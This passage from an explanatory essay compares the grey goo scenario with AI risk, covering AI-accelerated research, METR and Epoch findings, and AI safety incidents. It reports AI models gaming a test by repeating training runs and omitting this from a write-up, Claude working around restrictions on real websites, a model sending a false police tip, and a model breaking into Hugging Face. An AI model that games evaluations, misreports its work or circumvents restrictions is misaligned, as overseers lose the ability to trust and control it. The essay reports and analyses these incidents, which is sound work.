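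These figures give good reason to doubt that replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, as Drexler had written. But they depend on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler thought a nearly perfect process might waste only a thousandth as much, which would allow a final doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the environment. Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

Heat would also limit replicators less if they did not eat living things. Freitas imagined airborne machines that built copies of themselves from atmospheric gases and ran on sunlight. If they spread without delay, the descendants of a single machine could block 1 percent of the world's sunlight in 1.85 days and all of it about three and a half hours later. He expected dust monitors to detect them sooner, and he designed a fleet of defensive nanorobots to sweep them out of the air with nets.

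Freitas found his results reassuring because a slow disaster would give people time to respond, but the defenses he proposed were as hypothetical as the replicators. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, satellite monitoring for unexplained heat, and a long research program on defense. His analysis therefore supports a slower version of the grey goo scenario more than it supports dismissing the scenario.

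### AI that improves AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems become more capable, but adding more of them doesn't speed up progress the way adding replicators speeds up copying. Two replicators with enough raw material make twice as many copies as one, but two researchers who share a computer don't make twice as many discoveries, because testing ideas about AI takes computing power.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

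progress in software ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In this model, labor includes work by both people and AI. If computing power stays the same, doubling the labor makes progress only about 46 percent faster, and ten times the labor makes it about three and a half times as fast. Computing power limits progress roughly as the chemicals in Drexler's bottle limit replication, except that a company can keep buying more computing power.

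The best evidence on whether the process has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

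METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, which then accounts for much of the gain.

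Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, drew a more alarming conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasoned that computing power limits how much faster researchers can make progress, so AI must be multiplying their labor by far more than two to double the overall pace. She estimated a factor of about ten, but was very uncertain. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

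This depends on whether AI research keeps accelerating, which past acceleration does not prove. Cotra acknowledges that researchers find the easy improvements first, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's finding rests partly on evidence that is not public.

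### Whether AI can invent its own improvements

A more direct way to look for a bottleneck is to ask AI to do the research, as the research group Epoch AI did in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new way of training AI. For comparison, Epoch used a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this technique. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train AI, and no internet access.

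Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of it, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for that, the figure was 15 percent, and even that improvement seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that some would score well by chance. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the effect this would have. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up.

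Newer models that probably knew the human technique from their training data did better but still did not match it. This suggests that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks. But the test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Other tests show a similar pattern. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports two case studies in which agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

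AI does much better when a computer can score the result. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that rewrote a small but heavily used piece of software and made it more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task called the result legitimate but said it resembled what the best people were already doing. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people made one of the deepest improvements, a new training method that cut the time by 21 percent.

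AI is already speeding up its own development, whereas nobody has seen the replicators in the grey goo scenario start to copy themselves. But people still supply much of the invention and judgment in AI development, and skeptics can reasonably expect this to hold progress back for some time.

A limit on growth also does less to rule out an AI disaster than to rule out grey goo. Replicators would have to consume most of the living world to cause the feared catastrophe, so anything that stopped them early would prevent it. AI would be dangerous once it became better than people at whatever they do to keep control of it, and nobody knows whether the limits on computing power and experiments would stop it from reaching that point.

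### A technology that exists

In 2026, the most advanced work toward Drexler's assembler placed a few carbon atoms at a time on very cold silicon. By contrast, more than a billion people use AI every day, and researchers can measure its progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 40 AI tests into a single scale. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The top score had risen by about 14 points a year over the preceding two years.

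A number on an abstract scale means little by itself, and a second measure is easier to picture. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that AI can complete half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists the results:

| Year | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | about 6 hours |
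| Early 2026 | about 12 hours |

That is between ten and eleven doublings in roughly four years. Clark cofounded Anthropic, but METR made the measurements. Drexler's imagined replicator would have doubled as many times in three hours, so people have so far had far more time to react to AI than they would have had with the replicators.

AI progress is still fast by the standards of governments. In early 2026, an Anthropic model scored below 10 percent on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that a later Anthropic model scored 88 percent. AI then answered questions that no person had answered. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This conjecture concerns how long certain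 logic problems take to solve, and computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

AI models that solve such problems can still fall short at real work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. The index therefore misses something that matters at work, which is a reason to be cautious about treating its rise as a countdown to superintelligence.

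METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. This problem did not arise with grey goo because there were no assemblers to measure.

### Money and motive

Nanotechnology attracted billions of dollars, but hardly any went toward replicators. Investment in AI pays for more capable AI, which is what people are worried about. The money also increasingly comes from customers. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over the two years. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce the next models.

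Large investments do not show that a technology is dangerous, or even that it will do what investors expect. Nanotechnology was also once forecast to become a trillion-dollar market. But people now pay for AI that works, whereas nobody could buy anything made by a molecular assembler.

The motives differ even more. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory could do everything people wanted from a replicator, so nobody had much reason to build a replicator. AI companies compete to build more capable systems, and some openly intend to automate AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the first company to do this could gain a decisive advantage, which gives all of them a strong incentive to take people out of the research.

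Skeptics can partly answer this by pointing out that companies want capable AI but not AI that disobeys them, just as Drexler's factory owners would not have wanted machines that escaped and consumed their surroundings. Customers will not pay for an assistant they cannot trust. Competition is also not the only influence on AI development, since several executives have endorsed slowing it down for safety reasons.

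Useful machines are harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI than in nanotechnology. Drexler's factory arm could not move about, feed itself or copy itself in the wild, and it did not need those abilities to be useful. Companies sell AI agents because the agents can work for hours without supervision and find ways around obstacles. An agent needs the same abilities to get around a deliberate restriction.

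### Evidence of the hazard

The self-replicating nanomachines of the grey goo scenario were never built, so none could malfunction, but AI systems have already done things their developers did not intend, both in tests and in real-world use.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One of the company's smaller models submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the effects as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

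Other companies have similar problems. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that the model sometimes cheats, according to OpenAI's own safety document. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face is a more serious case.

These incidents did little damage, and none came close to a catastrophe. They also do not show that the models wanted anything. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the inflated results in Epoch's test came from deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. A skeptic may fairly call them all software faults of the kind engineers find and fix every day.

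Still, they are evidence about one step in the argument for AI risk, the claim that developers cannot reliably keep capable systems within the limits they set. A fault that leads a program to look for a way around a barrier is more worrying than one that makes it crash, because a more capable program would find more ways around. Nobody could collect such evidence for grey goo, so Drexler and Joy had to reason from bacteria.

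METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of these dangers in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

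A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the danger that AI research might speed up beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Skeptics can cite both reviews, in which an outside group with unusual access agreed that the risk was low. But the reason METR gave in October will not hold indefinitely. People are safe from replicators because nobody can build one, which is still true after 40 years. If people are safe from AI mainly because it is not yet capable enough, each more capable model makes them less safe unless the safeguards improve too.

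### An unsolved step

There is evidence that AI is capable and sometimes disobedient, but skeptics are right that the claim that it will kill everyone still rests on argument rather than evidence, as it did for grey goo.

The specific AI scenarios have weak points. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes RAND Corporation research that concluded AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. RAND thought this could change if militaries gave AI a role in the decisions. In RAND's scenario for an attack with a new disease, people planned the attack and carried it out. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, has admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

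Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press that the arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He also thinks AI companies find the arguments tempting because they help with recruiting.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) considers it too glib to explain the disagreement about AI risk by self-interest. He points out that many people who worry about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and that skeptics who hope to profit from AI also want to stay alive. He thinks the two sides sincerely start from different assumptions.

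AI companies' interests are a reason to trust some of their statements less than others. A company gains when people believe its models are powerful, so outsiders should want independent evidence before accepting that AI has doubled its rate of progress. It gains much less by reporting that one of its models sent a false murder tip to the police. The incident reports are therefore more credible than the predictions, although a company still chooses what to disclose.

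Nielsen also thinks many people dismiss the danger because they find a rogue AI implausible. His main worry is that very capable AI would help people discover cheap and easy ways to cause mass death. One of his examples, mirror bacteria, is closer to grey goo than anything in today's nanotechnology. These would be living cells built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize them, so the bacteria could spread unchecked and drive many species to extinction.

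Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so this warning is conditional too. But it has better support than the grey goo warning, because bacteria already feed on raw organic matter and copy themselves, which leaves fewer unproven steps. The warning also came from scientists who had been working toward mirror life and publicly gave up that work. If AI made such organisms much easier to build, a version of the grey goo fear could come true without assemblers.

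Nielsen thinks the best reply to such fears is that people usually deal with dangers as they arise, as they did with the damage to the ozone layer. This approach has worked for most inventions, but it requires the danger to grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up, so the pace of AI progress matters a great deal to the argument.

### What AI researchers expect

Many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but their estimates are opinions. The best-known large survey, from 2023, covered almost 3,000 researchers. Transformer reports that their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of AI doing every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

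The surveyed researchers also estimated the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent, but it rose to 10 percent when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. An outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so either the wording affected the answers or the researchers who answered the two versions differed by chance.

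This survey is good evidence that concern about extinction from AI extends well beyond a small subculture. It is better evidence than the 2008 conference questionnaire, which also had a median of 5 percent but mostly reached specialists in other subjects. It is still poor evidence that the true probability is 5 percent, because knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. The survey also came before most of the progress and all of the incidents described here.

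### The comparison in brief

| | Grey goo | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that feeds on itself | Replicators would build replicators | AI already speeds up some AI research |
| Main limits on growth | Food, materials and waste heat | Computing power, experiments and good ideas |
| State of the technology | A few carbon atoms placed at a time | In use by more than a billion people |
| Money | Almost none for replicators | Large and growing, partly from customers |
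| Reason to build it | Little, since a factory would do | Strong competition for more capable systems |
| Evidence of the hazard | None beyond comparisons with living things | Minor incidents and cheating in tests |
| View of people in the field | Mostly dismissive | Divided, with many seriously concerned |
| Path to extinction | Argued, never observed | Argued, never observed |
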